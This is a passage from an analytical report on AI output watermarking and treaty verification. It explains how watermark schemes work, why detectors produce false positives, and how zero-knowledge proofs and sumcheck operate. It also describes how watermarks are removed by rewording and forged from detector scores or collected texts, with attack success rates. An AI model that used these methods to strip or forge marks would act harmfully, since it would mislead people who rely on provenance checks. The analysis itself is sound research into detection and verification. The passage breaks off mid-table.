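A watermark can be added only where the model has more than one plausible next token. Anthropic's example of text with only one correct continuation is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…". If the model gives "Mathematica" a 99.9% chance and the word is on the red list, a δ of 0.62 raises the chance of a green token from 0.1% to less than 0.2%. In a tournament, nearly every candidate would be "Mathematica", so it would win whatever its g-values were.

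Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can get more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. A detector needs roughly 10 bits of evidence to bring the false-positive rate down to one in 1,000. Ten choices between two equally likely tokens can supply at most that much, but if one of the two tokens has a 99% chance, more than 120 choices are needed. Computer code is full of these lopsided choices, because a different symbol would often break the program. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) presents two schemes designed for this kind of text.

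Limiting the key's influence makes watermarks in predictable text even harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study how uncertain the model must be for detection to succeed. They measure uncertainty as the chance that the next token is not the most likely one. In a long, unedited text of n tokens, Gumbel-max needs an uncertainty above roughly 1/n, and textGrain with a table of fixed width needs about 1/√n. For 10,000 tokens, these thresholds are about 0.01% and 1%. The results ignore constant factors, so they show how the thresholds change with text length but not exactly where a real detector would fail.

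When Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on code from two models, detection was near chance for both. With the watermark, the share of correct programs fell by three percentage points for one model and by too little to measure for the other.

### Watermarks that nobody can see without the key

A single Gumbel-max answer looks like ordinary output, but someone who asks the same question a hundred times will notice that the answers never vary. The cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set a stricter standard, under which a watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked model from the original, even after asking many questions of their choice.

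Their construction begins each response with truly random choices and continues until the model had at most, say, a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of writing that exact opening. The sampler then combines the opening with the key to generate the pseudorandom numbers for the rest. Two responses will almost never share an opening, so the numbers do not repeat. Nothing in the text marks where the opening ends, so the detector tries every stretch of the text as a possible opening.

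The scheme assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This assumption is among the weakest in cryptography, and it guarantees that the mark stays invisible. The designers can also make false alarms as rare as they like for text written without the key. Whether the detector finds a real mark is a matter of probability and depends on how much choice the model had. At half a bit of entropy per token, the opening alone would take about 256 tokens, so a shorter answer would carry no mark. An edit to the opening also destroys the starting point for everything after it.

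### Codes that survive edits

Christ and Gunn later proposed pseudorandom codes to help watermarks survive edits. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits arrive wrong. A pseudorandom code does this too, but its output looks random to anyone without the key, so the sampler can use it in place of random numbers.

One construction hides many parity checks in the string. A check might be that bits 2, 7 and 11 include an even number of ones. Unmarked text satisfies about half of the checks by chance. If the sampling process and later edits together flip 10% of the bits in a marked text, a check on three bits still holds when an even number of them flipped, which has probability (1 + 0.8³)/2, or about 76%. Out of 200 checks, about 151 will hold, compared with about 100 in unmarked text. If the checks behave independently, the green-list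 formula gives a z of about 7.

Small checks are easier for an attacker to discover, but with ten bits in each check, only 55% would hold after the same damage and z would fall to about 1.5. The detector would then need much more text. Insertions and deletions also weaken detection because they shift all the later bits.

The security of this construction depends on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, which means solving a large system of yes-or-no equations when some of the given answers are wrong. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, but proving the construction secure requires either a particularly strong form of that assumption or a second assumption, that nobody can find the hidden checks. These assumptions keep the mark secret, but heavy enough editing can still remove it.

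### Detection with a public key

In the schemes described so far, the sampler and the detector use the same secret key. If A gave B the key, B could watermark its own texts and attribute them to A. If A kept the key and ran the detector itself, B would have to trust the results A reported.

A digital signature avoids this problem because the key that checks it cannot produce it. In one publicly detectable design, the sampler writes an opening passage, signs its hash with a secret key and hides the signature in the text that follows. It hides each bit by rewriting a short block of tokens until the first bit of the block's hash matches, which takes two attempts on average. At four tokens per block, a compact 384-bit signature would fill about 1,500 tokens. Anyone with the public key can extract the signature and check it against the opening.

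False alarms are then practically impossible as long as nobody can forge signatures. For compact signatures, this requires certain elliptic-curve problems to be hard to solve. B could also show the result to third states. But the design needs long text in which the model has many plausible words to choose from, and in the basic version, changing one word of the opening invalidates the signature. Newer proposals use robust signatures, which remain valid if the text is close enough to what the signer approved.

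TextSeal2 offers a compromise that requires fewer resources. Its developer can publish one of the two keys so that anyone can run a weaker statistical test, and keep the other private for full-strength detection. The scheme can also merge more keys, one for each verifier. With four keys, the numbers from any one key correlate half as strongly with the sampler's choices as the numbers from the full set.

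All of these methods work in the sampler, so whoever holds the weights can run the model with an ordinary sampler and get unmarked text. Christ, Gunn and colleagues instead put the watermark into the weights and prove that, under certain conditions, it cannot be removed. GaussMark, one of the schemes that Dao and colleagues tested, also works this way. It adds a small amount of random noise to part of the model, and the noise is the key. The detector needs the original model to measure whether shifting its weights in the direction of that noise would make a text more likely.

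### Images and signed labels

An image has far more room for a hidden pattern than a paragraph does. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture. Tree-Ring puts the key's pattern into the starting noise, and its detector runs the process backwards to recover it. Stable Signature retrains the last part of the generator so that every picture contains a fixed string of bits. If the string has 48 bits and the detector recovers 41 of them correctly, the chance of matching at least that many by guessing is about three in 10 million, assuming that the bits read from unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses.

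Files can also carry a signed label. The industry standard for these labels is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The program that makes a picture attaches a short, signed record of where the picture came from, including a hash of its content. If someone alters the picture without updating the record, the hash in the record no longer matches the content.

A C2PA label gives a cryptographic guarantee, provided that nobody has misused the signing key, and it has no false-positive rate in the ordinary sense. But the label is stored in the file's metadata, so a screenshot copies the picture without it, and a file with no label could have come from anywhere. A watermark may survive a screenshot but gives only statistical evidence. According to Rijo, OpenAI has combined the two methods since May 2026, adding SynthID watermarks to images that already carried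 C2PA labels.

### Deployment under Article 50

Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024. Most other large developers followed only after European law required it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose obligations took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Providers had until 2 December to make older models comply, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

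About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The law firm ArentFox Schiff writes in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that the code requires signatories to mark generated text longer than 200 tokens and to forbid users, in their terms of service, from removing the marks.

Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text for Claude models released after 2 August. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. Rijo reports that OpenAI announced in October that it would add textGrain to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and that customers who build on its models elsewhere can switch it on. On 2 December the French company Mistral published its own Gumbel-max scheme in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, with a detection rate of 91–95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

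Detection has lagged behind marking. OpenAI offers its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. In August, Anthropic promised a detection service but gave no date. In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Aaronson said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools. There is also no common detector, because each company's key works only on that company's mark. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists a unified approach to detection among the properties that marking methods should have.

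Outsiders cannot check the deployed systems either. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by checking which key matches. Google's published method and Anthropic's description both rule this out, but no outside test could confirm it. B would have the same problem, because a key that A handed over might work only on the texts A chose to show.

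## Where watermarks fail and what they could check under a treaty

If A gives B a key that works on all text generated by A's companies' public services, B can run the detector itself. But B needs to know how often the detector flags text that A's models had no part in. The advertised false-positive rate, typically 1%, is usually an average over all the keys a company might have drawn, so the rate for B's key may be different.

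### The average key and the key in use

Dao and colleagues measured how far the false-positive rates of individual keys differ from the average. They drew 1,000 random keys for each scheme and set the detectors to a 1% false-positive rate. They then ran the detectors on 11 collections of unmarked text, using the first 1,000 tokens of each of 10,000 documents per collection. They called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection. Fewer than one key in 1,000 would exceed that threshold by chance alone.

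Averaged over the keys, every scheme with a formula for its false-positive rate stayed at or very near the target, but many individual keys did not. On the worst collection for each scheme, about 15% of keys were bad for green lists and for Gumbel-max, 17% for GaussMark, and 5% for SynthID-Text with a detector that simply averages the g-values. textGrain also had about 5% bad keys, although Dao and colleagues had to rebuild its detector from OpenAI's technical report.

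A watermark detector has marginal validity if its false-positive rate, averaged over all possible keys, is at most the target, and conditional validity if the rate is at most the target for the key in use. Suppose the target is 1%, and one key in ten flags 10% of human writing while the others flag none. The average is 1%, so the detector has marginal validity, but a company that draws the bad key will flag human writing at ten times the target rate for as long as it uses that key.

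Bad keys arise because human texts share phrases. If a green-list scheme uses only the preceding token as context, and the key puts "the" on the green list after "of", nearly every English text gets some extra green tokens. SynthID-Text and textGrain use the four preceding tokens, and the same four rarely recur except in repetitive material such as the licence notices in computer code. When Dao and colleagues lengthened the context of a simplified green-list detector from one token to four, the share of bad keys fell from 12% to zero on web text and from 8% to 2% on code. However, with a longer context, each word an editor changes disrupts the watermark at more positions.

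### A detector calibrated on web text

A company can also set the threshold by experiment. It scores a large sample of unmarked text with its own key and picks the score that only 1% of the sample exceeds. This gives a false-positive rate of about 1% for that key, as long as later unmarked texts resemble the sample.

Google's paper on SynthID-Text focuses on a trained detector, which learns to weigh the g-values instead of averaging them. There is no formula for the scores this detector gives unmarked text, so its threshold can only be set by calibration. Dao and colleagues calibrated it for each of 1,000 keys on 10,000 passages of web text, then tested it on other material.

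| Unmarked text | Trained detector, calibrated on web text | Simple averaging detector |
|---|---|---|
| New passages of web text | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Company emails | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| European Parliament debates | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Court opinions | 20.8% | 1.0% |
| Python code | 34.1% | 1.0% |

The table gives the average key's false-positive rate at a 1% target. With the trained detector, no key was bad on new web text or Wikipedia, but all 1,000 were bad on each of the last four collections. B's inspectors would mostly read official prose, which is much closer to parliamentary debates than to web pages, so they would wrongly flag about a fifth of it.

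The averaging detector reads the same watermark and stays near 1%, so the watermark itself is not at fault. Dao and colleagues suspect that the deployed systems use a version of the trained detector but could not confirm it. When they calibrated thresholds on one year's web pages and tested them on pages from later years, the share of bad keys grew with the gap in years for several schemes, and fastest for the trained detector.

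### Testing at α²/4

Dao and colleagues propose a fix that makes the test so strict that few keys can be bad, without checking each key. If the target rate is α, the detector runs at α²/4. For a target of 1%, that is 0.0025%, or one in 40,000.

The proof uses Markov's inequality, under which a quantity that is never negative can be at least k times its average in at most 1/k of cases. Here the quantity is a key's false-positive rate, which averages at most 0.0025% over all keys. A rate of 0.5% is 200 times that, so at most one key in 200, or 0.5%, can have a higher rate. A company that draws a key at random therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of getting such a key, and any other key wrongly flags at most 0.5% of texts. The two risks total at most the promised 1%. Dao and colleagues also prove that no looser threshold would guarantee this for every scheme with marginal validity.

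With the stricter threshold, they found no bad keys for any scheme the repair covers, but the detector misses more marked text. On 1,000-token texts, detection fell from 98.6% to 95.3% for Gumbel-max, from 97.8% to 93.4% for SynthID-Text with the averaging detector, and from 99.4% to 89.4% for GaussMark, while textGrain stayed at 99.9%. The loss is larger for short texts. If 65% of the tokens in marked text are green, compared with 50% in other text, a marked passage needs about 60 tokens to have an even chance of detection at the 1% threshold and about 180 at the 0.0025% threshold.

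The repair does not work for the trained SynthID detector, because the proof assumes that the false-positive rate, averaged over keys, is low for any kind of text. On Python code, the trained detector's average was 34%. A company would also need about 40,000 calibration passages for each key, because a sample of n passages cannot support a false-positive rate below 1/(n + 1). Even then, the result would hold only for similar texts.

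Rivals also need a way to ensure that the key is random. A could try thousands of keys and keep one that flags a lot of innocent text, so that B's correct alarms would be lost among false ones. To prevent this, A could commit to a random string, B could then announce another, and the two strings together would determine the key. A could still use a different key in practice. *VOW* (2026) describes a detection method in which a positive result shows that a text is consistent with a key the provider has committed to, which at least stops the provider from changing keys between tests.

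### What outsiders cannot test

B would also like to know how the watermark behaves in the services people use. Nemecek and colleagues collected 12 disputed claims about deployed watermarks from users and companies, and sorted them by the evidence that would settle each. Outsiders can settle only one of them on a deployed system, Anthropic's claim that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Inspection so far supports that claim.

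Determining whether a watermark harms quality requires comparing answers from the same model with and without it, and no company has released such pairs. Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, using 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall win rate of marked over unmarked prose, from a judge model that called most pairs a tie | 50.1% | 51.5% |
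| Programs that passed their tests, marked and unmarked | 61.8% and 61.4% | 60.7% and 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Chance that a marked program outscores an unmarked one | 55% | 57% |

The detection rates for prose are measured at a 1% false-positive rate. They are far below the 89% that Sander and colleagues reported for the same scheme on 200-token answers, at a stricter setting but with a different model. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the model and settings used. In the last row, a detector that guessed would score 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

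A company has good reason to switch the watermark off for predictable text such as code. No company discloses whether it does this or for what share of its output, so even if companies had a duty to mark everything, code could go unmarked without anyone noticing. A company could easily publish this setting without revealing anything about the key.

How companies assign keys is harder to check. If a user suspects a company of tracing people with personal keys, neither the user nor the company can prove whether everyone gets the same key. Publishing a working key would not settle the question, because the company could mark the same text with a second, personal key. Someone would have to inspect the company's records to see how many keys exist, who holds them and which customers they are assigned to. Nemecek and colleagues compare this to the key audits of other security-critical systems and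 point out that no accredited body audits watermark keys. If B's officials use A's commercial services, they have the same worry on a larger scale.

### Removal and forgery

An attacker can remove a watermark to hide a model's part in a text, or forge one to blame the model for a text it did not write. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats resistance to removal and resistance to forgery as separate requirements, since a mark that survives cropping and compression may still be easy to copy onto another picture. The requirements also conflict, and the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes robust watermarks as inherently vulnerable to forgery. If a mark survives small edits, someone can add the word "not" to a sentence and reverse its meaning without removing the model's mark.

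Companies usually justify keeping their detectors private by saying a public one would help attackers. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much it would help. They watermarked about 1,000 answers with each of four versions of green lists and Gumbel-max, then attacked them with three levels of access to the detector. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the four versions, with the detector set to a 0.1% false-positive rate.

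| What the attacker can see | Removal by rewording the whole text | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rewording | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70–95% | 2–34% | under 1% | under 1% |
| A yes or no for each text | 81–99% | 2–40% | about 1% or less | under 1% |
| A score for every token | over 99% | 16–99% | 6–79% | 1–56% |

Removing a watermark hardly depends on access to the detector, because plain rewording already works most of the time, but forging one depends on it heavily. A could give B a detector that returns only yes or no without adding much to either risk. A copy of the key would make forgery easier, because B could compute a score for every token.

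Forgers can also learn a watermark's pattern without a detector, by collecting a large number of marked texts. Milis and colleagues found that this worked on most texts when the scheme used the two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% when it used three. A rival state can buy as many marked texts as it wants, so this threat matters more between states than between a company and its customers.

Milis and colleagues show that the two-key compromise, in which the provider publishes one key and keeps the other, also helps expose forgeries. A forger who works with the public key raises the public score but not the private one, and testing for this imbalance catches most crude forgeries. When the forger knew about the test and stopped early, up to 45% of forgeries still got through, but only when the public detector revealed a score for every token. Under a treaty, a joint inspectorate could hold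 the private key. If A held it alone, A could dismiss any embarrassing text as a forgery, and nobody could check the claim.

Short texts give even weaker evidence. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three schemes against US federal courts' standards for scientific evidence, which include a known error rate. For each scheme, the detector recognised only five to nine of 30 unaltered marked texts. Rewording the recognised texts removed the mark in 199 of 200 attempts. The open-source SynthID detector also flagged 10 of 184 human-written samples, including a standard typing-practice sentence. These rates are rough because the samples were small and the texts were only 50 tokens long, a quarter of the length at which the European code of practice begins to require a mark. But Tamim and Khan also cite a larger comparison of ten schemes, in which a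 single rewrite by ChatGPT cut detection below 30% for every scheme.

### The impossibility theorem and its premises

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, better engineering cannot produce a strong watermark. A watermark is strong if no attacker with feasible computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only a specified list of changes, and at a minimum it survives copying and pasting.

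One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt as the original. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and, if repeated, soon lead to any part of the set of good answers. This last property, called rapid mixing, means that after enough changes the current answer no longer depends on the original.

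By the theorem, such an attacker can almost always turn a marked answer into an unmarked one of at least equal quality. A detector with few false alarms has to treat most possible good answers as unmarked, because a person might have written any of them. A long random walk ends at a typical good answer, which has no mark. The attacker does not need the key or any knowledge of the scheme, and does not have to preserve the meaning. For a school essay, a different essay that would get the same grade is enough.

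Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarking schemes. Average z-scores fell from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6, too low to count as evidence of a watermark even at a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4, as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found that both fell short. To test for mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times and asked language models which answer the result had come from. The models eventually got all 4,555 cases right, so the altered text could still be traced to its original. To test the judging of quality, they compared automatic judges with people, and the best judge scored 77% on a measure that combines two kinds of error. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, but the success rate fell to 10%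 once people had rejected the results that had become worse.

These results weaken the claim that the theorem describes real attacks, but they do not show that marks are hard to remove. The mixing test is stricter than an attack requires, because a story can lose its token pattern and still keep the plot that reveals its origin. Success rates also varied widely around the averages. Rewriting sentence by sentence succeeded 75% of the time against one scheme, and 49% after human review. Milis and colleagues removed green-list marks, which both papers tested, at least 90% of the time by plain rewording, although that figure includes any texts that the rewording made worse. The automatic judges that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, and Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

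This dispute matters little between states. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that removal attacks are interesting only if the attacker is weaker than the marked model, since a stronger attacker could write a fresh answer itself. A has the marked model's weights, so it can run the model without the watermark.

### What a mark would tell B

If B finds the mark of one of A's companies in a text, then a service with that company's key probably had a part in writing it. The mark doesn't identify who asked for the text. A third state that wants to blame A for a propaganda campaign can open an account with A's most popular chatbot and have it write the propaganda, which will then carry a genuine mark. It could also frame A by forging the mark, but that is harder. The mark also doesn't show that the model was the author. Nemecek and colleagues list it as an acknowledged limitation of Anthropic's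 watermark that text written by a person and edited by the model also carries the mark.

If B finds no mark, it learns almost nothing. A person may have written the text, or a company's model may have marked it with a different key. The text may be too short or too predictable to carry a detectable mark, or someone may have reworded it. A's army may also have run its own model with an ordinary sampler, which adds no mark, and this is the case B most wants to know about. Even if all of A's public services marked their output perfectly, the marks would not let B check any of the eight claims behind the promises that A and B signed, because those promises concern chips, training runs and weights.

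Watermarks are more useful for agreements about the output itself.

### Labelling duties

Countries A and B might agree that their commercial AI services must watermark what they generate. Each side could check this by buying answers from the other's services through ordinary accounts. Suppose B buys 300 answers of 400 tokens each and uses a detector that recognises 59% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of others. The detector would flag about 177 answers if the service marks everything, and about 90 if it marks half. Chance would typically shift either number by only eight or nine, so B could easily tell the two apart even though the detector misses 41% of marked texts. The check fails if the service recognises B's accounts and treats them differently, so B would have to buy through people whom A does not suspect.

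A would gain little by breaching such a duty, so a modest chance of exposure might be enough to deter it. Agreeing on what the duty covers would be harder. Cao and colleagues report that China already requires marks on AI-generated content so that regulators can trace it, while the European Union stresses transparency for users and the United States relies on a mix of guidelines and voluntary standards. Lawmakers differ even within one country. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 American and European policy documents from 2022 to the start of 2025, most of them bills, and found little agreement on goals or methods. Six of the bills did not define artificial intelligence, and some covered only deceptive content.

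### Licensed models

Suppose A lets 1,000 foreign firms use a powerful model on condition that they do not share its output. If A's servers mark each firm's text with a different key, A can check a leaked document against all the keys to find the firm it came from. Anthropic and Google say they do not do this kind of tracing, but here the licence would disclose it.

Checking more keys produces more false alarms. At a 1% false-positive rate per key, a document with no watermark would match the keys of about ten of the 1,000 firms. To keep the chance of accusing anyone wrongly at 1%, A has to test each key at a 0.001% false-positive rate, which requires longer documents. A firm that plans to break its licence can reword the text first, so the method mainly catches careless copying. The method also requires the model to stay on A's servers, unless A puts the watermark into the weights.

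### Models trained on marked output

Training a model on another model's answers, called distillation, can take much less computation than the original training. A treaty that limits only the computation in a training run might not cover a model made this way. If the answers were watermarked, the new model may faintly reproduce the watermark, because it has learned to favor the same tokens. B could check the output of A's models for traces of its own companies' watermarks without a key from A.

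B can detect a very weak signal with enough text. If the new model picks green tokens 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, 160,000 tokens give a z of 4, and B could collect those from 400 answers of 400 tokens each. But a bad key can produce the same small excess in text that has nothing to do with the watermark, and collecting more text doesn't average this excess away but makes it look more significant. B would have to check how much excess is normal by running the same test on models that cannot have seen the marked answers, or by repeating it with several hundred unused keys.

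A positive result would not establish where the training data came from. Marked text from commercial services is spreading across the web, so a developer who trains on web pages will pick some up without deliberately copying anyone. Developers who do copy deliberately can hide it. Tamim and Khan cite research in which the copier removed the traces during distillation, and other research that combined removal with forgery. At best, a positive result would give B grounds to ask A to show its training data.

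### Partial marking against misuse by others

A and B also have a common interest in limiting fraud and propaganda by groups that neither controls. Such groups often use commercial services for convenience. Zhang and colleagues concede that weak watermarks are useful here, even though they will not stop a determined attacker. They help to trace exact copies and let developers keep generated text out of their training data. They also make misuse more laborious, because a spammer has to reword every message to avoid leaving evidence.

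Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) argue in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that watermarks should be used to estimate how much of a large collection comes from AI, rather than to judge single texts. They compare this to testing a town's wastewater for disease, which shows how far an infection has spread without identifying anyone who has it. A music streaming service or an archive of scientific papers could estimate its share of AI material even if many marks are missing, provided that the share of marks that survives is roughly known and the companies cooperate.

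The estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate, however. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts carry a mark and the detector recognises half of those. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 500 marked posts and 990 unmarked ones, or 1,490 in total. With a key whose false-positive rate is 1.5%, it would flag 1,500 posts even if none carried a mark. Susser and colleagues regard watermark detectors as largely calibrated by construction, but the bad keys that Dao and colleagues found show that this is true of the average key, not every key. The stricter threshold solves most of this problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.0025%, a typical key would flag only two or three unmarked posts, so the signal would be unmistakable even if the detector recognised only 300 of the 1,000 marked ones.

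Such a count would give A and B a lower bound on how much AI text is in circulation. Groups that want to avoid being counted can run an open-weight model with an ordinary sampler, which adds no watermark. The more watermarking exposes these groups, the more reason they have to switch.

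## How a zero-knowledge proof of a computation works

Zero-knowledge proofs can test some claims about training runs and weights that watermarks cannot. The idea comes from mathematics, but it is easiest to understand through a proposal for inspecting nuclear warheads.

### Matching two warheads without looking inside

Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have let inspectors confirm the destruction of missiles and bombers, but not of warheads. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state. An inspector would have to confirm that the object the host country is about to take apart is a real warhead, but a measurement good enough to show this would also reveal the design. The traditional remedy is a machine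 that measures the secret data and displays only a green or a red light. The host has to trust that the machine does not leak the data, and the inspector has to trust that the host has not rigged the light.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain their alternative with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. The host has two bags and wants to show that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. It prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, it picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and the inspector counts the totals. If the totals are equal, so were the bags, but the random number conceals how many marbles each bag held.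 A host with unequal bags would have to rig one pair in advance, and the inspector would leave that pair for last only one time in ten.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The inspector first picks a reference warhead, called the template, from a deployed missile, because a fake there would be of little use to the host. Both sides then shine neutrons through the template and through the item under inspection. Each object has bubble detectors behind it, which contain no electronics and form a visible bubble when a neutron triggers them. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* proposes that the host load the detectors with bubbles beforehand, so that a real warhead brings every detector up to a total both sides have agreed on. Suppose the total is 1,000 and a real warhead lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles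 at a certain position. The host secretly preloads 600 there. The final count is about 1,000 at every position, so the counts contain no picture of the warhead.

The host prepares the detectors in pairs, and the inspector decides which one of each pair goes behind the template and which behind the item. Suppose the template lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles, and the item is a fake that lets through enough for 500. To make both counts 1,000, the host would have to preload 600 bubbles in one detector and 500 in the other and hope that the inspector put the first behind the template. If she swapped them, the counts would be 900 behind the template and 1,100 behind the fake. Chance typically shifts a count of 1,000 by only about 32, so she would notice. With ten such pairs, the host would escape detection about one time in 1,000.

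The protocol, which the three published in *Nature* in 2014, illustrates the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts, at least with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the verifier almost always rejects, whatever the prover does.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

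Cryptographers test for zero knowledge by asking whether the verifier could have produced the same record without the prover. Here the inspector could, because the bubble counts from the preload and the measurement both vary randomly, following a Poisson distribution, and so does their sum. An inspector who knows the agreed total can therefore use a computer to generate numbers with the same distribution, without measuring a warhead.

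This protection holds only if the item matches the template and the measurement goes as planned. A fake reveals something about how it differs from the template, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. Accidents also leak information. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that if the neutron source failed to fire, the detectors would show only the preloads, which amount to a negative image of the warhead.

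### From metal cubes to weapon parts

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. When the inspected pattern matched the reference, the counts in seven detectors varied around the agreed total by about as much as chance predicts. Three altered patterns gave clearly different counts. A fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a borderline result that chance alone would produce about once in 80 tests. They also calculated the risk that a host could cheat with ten objects, of which only the template is genuine. One time in ten, the host's prepared detectors all end up behind the intended objects, so the cheating goes undetected. If a single test also misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host escapes detection with probability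 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Repeating the inspection reduces this probability.

Fast neutrons detect changes of shape well but distinguish poorly between isotopes of an element, so a state might pass off reactor-grade plutonium as weapons-grade. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own energies. The host hides the exact readings by putting the same filter, whose composition is secret, in the beam for both objects. In experiments with molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium isotopes, the test detected objects with the wrong mixture. It also detected an object with the wrong shape, but only after the experimenters turned it, because it was built to look identical from the front.

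Kowitt and colleagues replaced the digital electronics of this method with about 500 simple components that inspectors can X-ray or take apart. Their device distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium, with odds of about one in a billion that the difference was due to chance, but they have not yet tested it against fakes of the wrong shape.

A design from Sandia avoids loading secrets into the equipment. It places two objects on opposite sides of a rotating mask, one half of which is open wherever the other half is closed. If the objects are identical, the radiation reaching a detector in the middle stays constant as the mask turns. In August 2025 the team tested it at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant on two assemblies resembling nuclear explosives but containing no high explosive. The *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau, 2025) says the design could show both a match and a mismatch.

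These experiments show that the physics works, though they mostly tested stand-ins. Digital proofs avoid many of the practical difficulties because numbers have no manufacturing tolerances and tests are easy to repeat.

### Turning a computation into equations

*Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) describes most practical proofs of computation as having two parts. First, the prover commits to a witness, which contains its secret data and usually the intermediate results of the computation. It then proves that the committed witness is valid. The fastest systems use a protocol called sumcheck for the second part.

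A witness is valid if it satisfies a list of polynomial equations. Suppose the computation adds a and b to get u, then multiplies u by c to get v. The equations are u − a − b = 0 and v − u × c = 0, and a valid witness for the inputs 2, 3 and 4 has u = 5 and v = 20. For a large AI model, the list would contain trillions of such equations.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work exactly. The integers modulo 101 are an example. After every operation, one divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, so 60 + 50 gives 9 and −1 is the same as 100. Fractions also become whole numbers, so one half is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1.

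Polynomials are useful because two different ones of low degree rarely agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the prover changes one number in a huge table, the polynomial that encodes the table changes almost everywhere, and the verifier can detect this by checking a random point. The secret fingerprint that an inspectorate could take of a file of weights relies on the same fact, but it requires the inspectorate to have the file.

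### Sumcheck with four numbers

Suppose A has spread one training run over four sites, which performed 0, 1, 3 and 6 units of computation, where a unit is 10²⁵ operations. The total is 10 units, exactly the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The treaty entitles B to know this total but not how A divided the work. A has committed to the four figures.

A labels each site with two bits, x and y. The polynomial g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y reproduces the table: g(0,0) = 0, g(1,0) = 1, g(0,1) = 3 and g(1,1) = 6. A claims that these values add up to 10. B could ask to see all four values, but sumcheck also works when the table is enormous and secret.

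In the first round, A adds up the values over y and leaves x as a variable, X. This gives g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + (3X + 3) = 4X + 3, which A sends to B. B checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, 3 + 7 = 10. A wrong message could also pass this check, so B picks a random number from the field, say 5, and computes 4 × 5 + 3 = 23. A must now show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 23.

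In the second round, A sends g(5,Y) = 13Y + 5. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 18, which add up to 23. B picks another random number, 7, and gets 13 × 7 + 5 = 96. The only remaining claim is that g(5,7) = 96, which is true because 70 + 5 + 21 = 96.

If A instead claims a total of 11, the honest first message would fail immediately because 3 + 7 is not 11, so A has to send a different line. The table compares the two runs.

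| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
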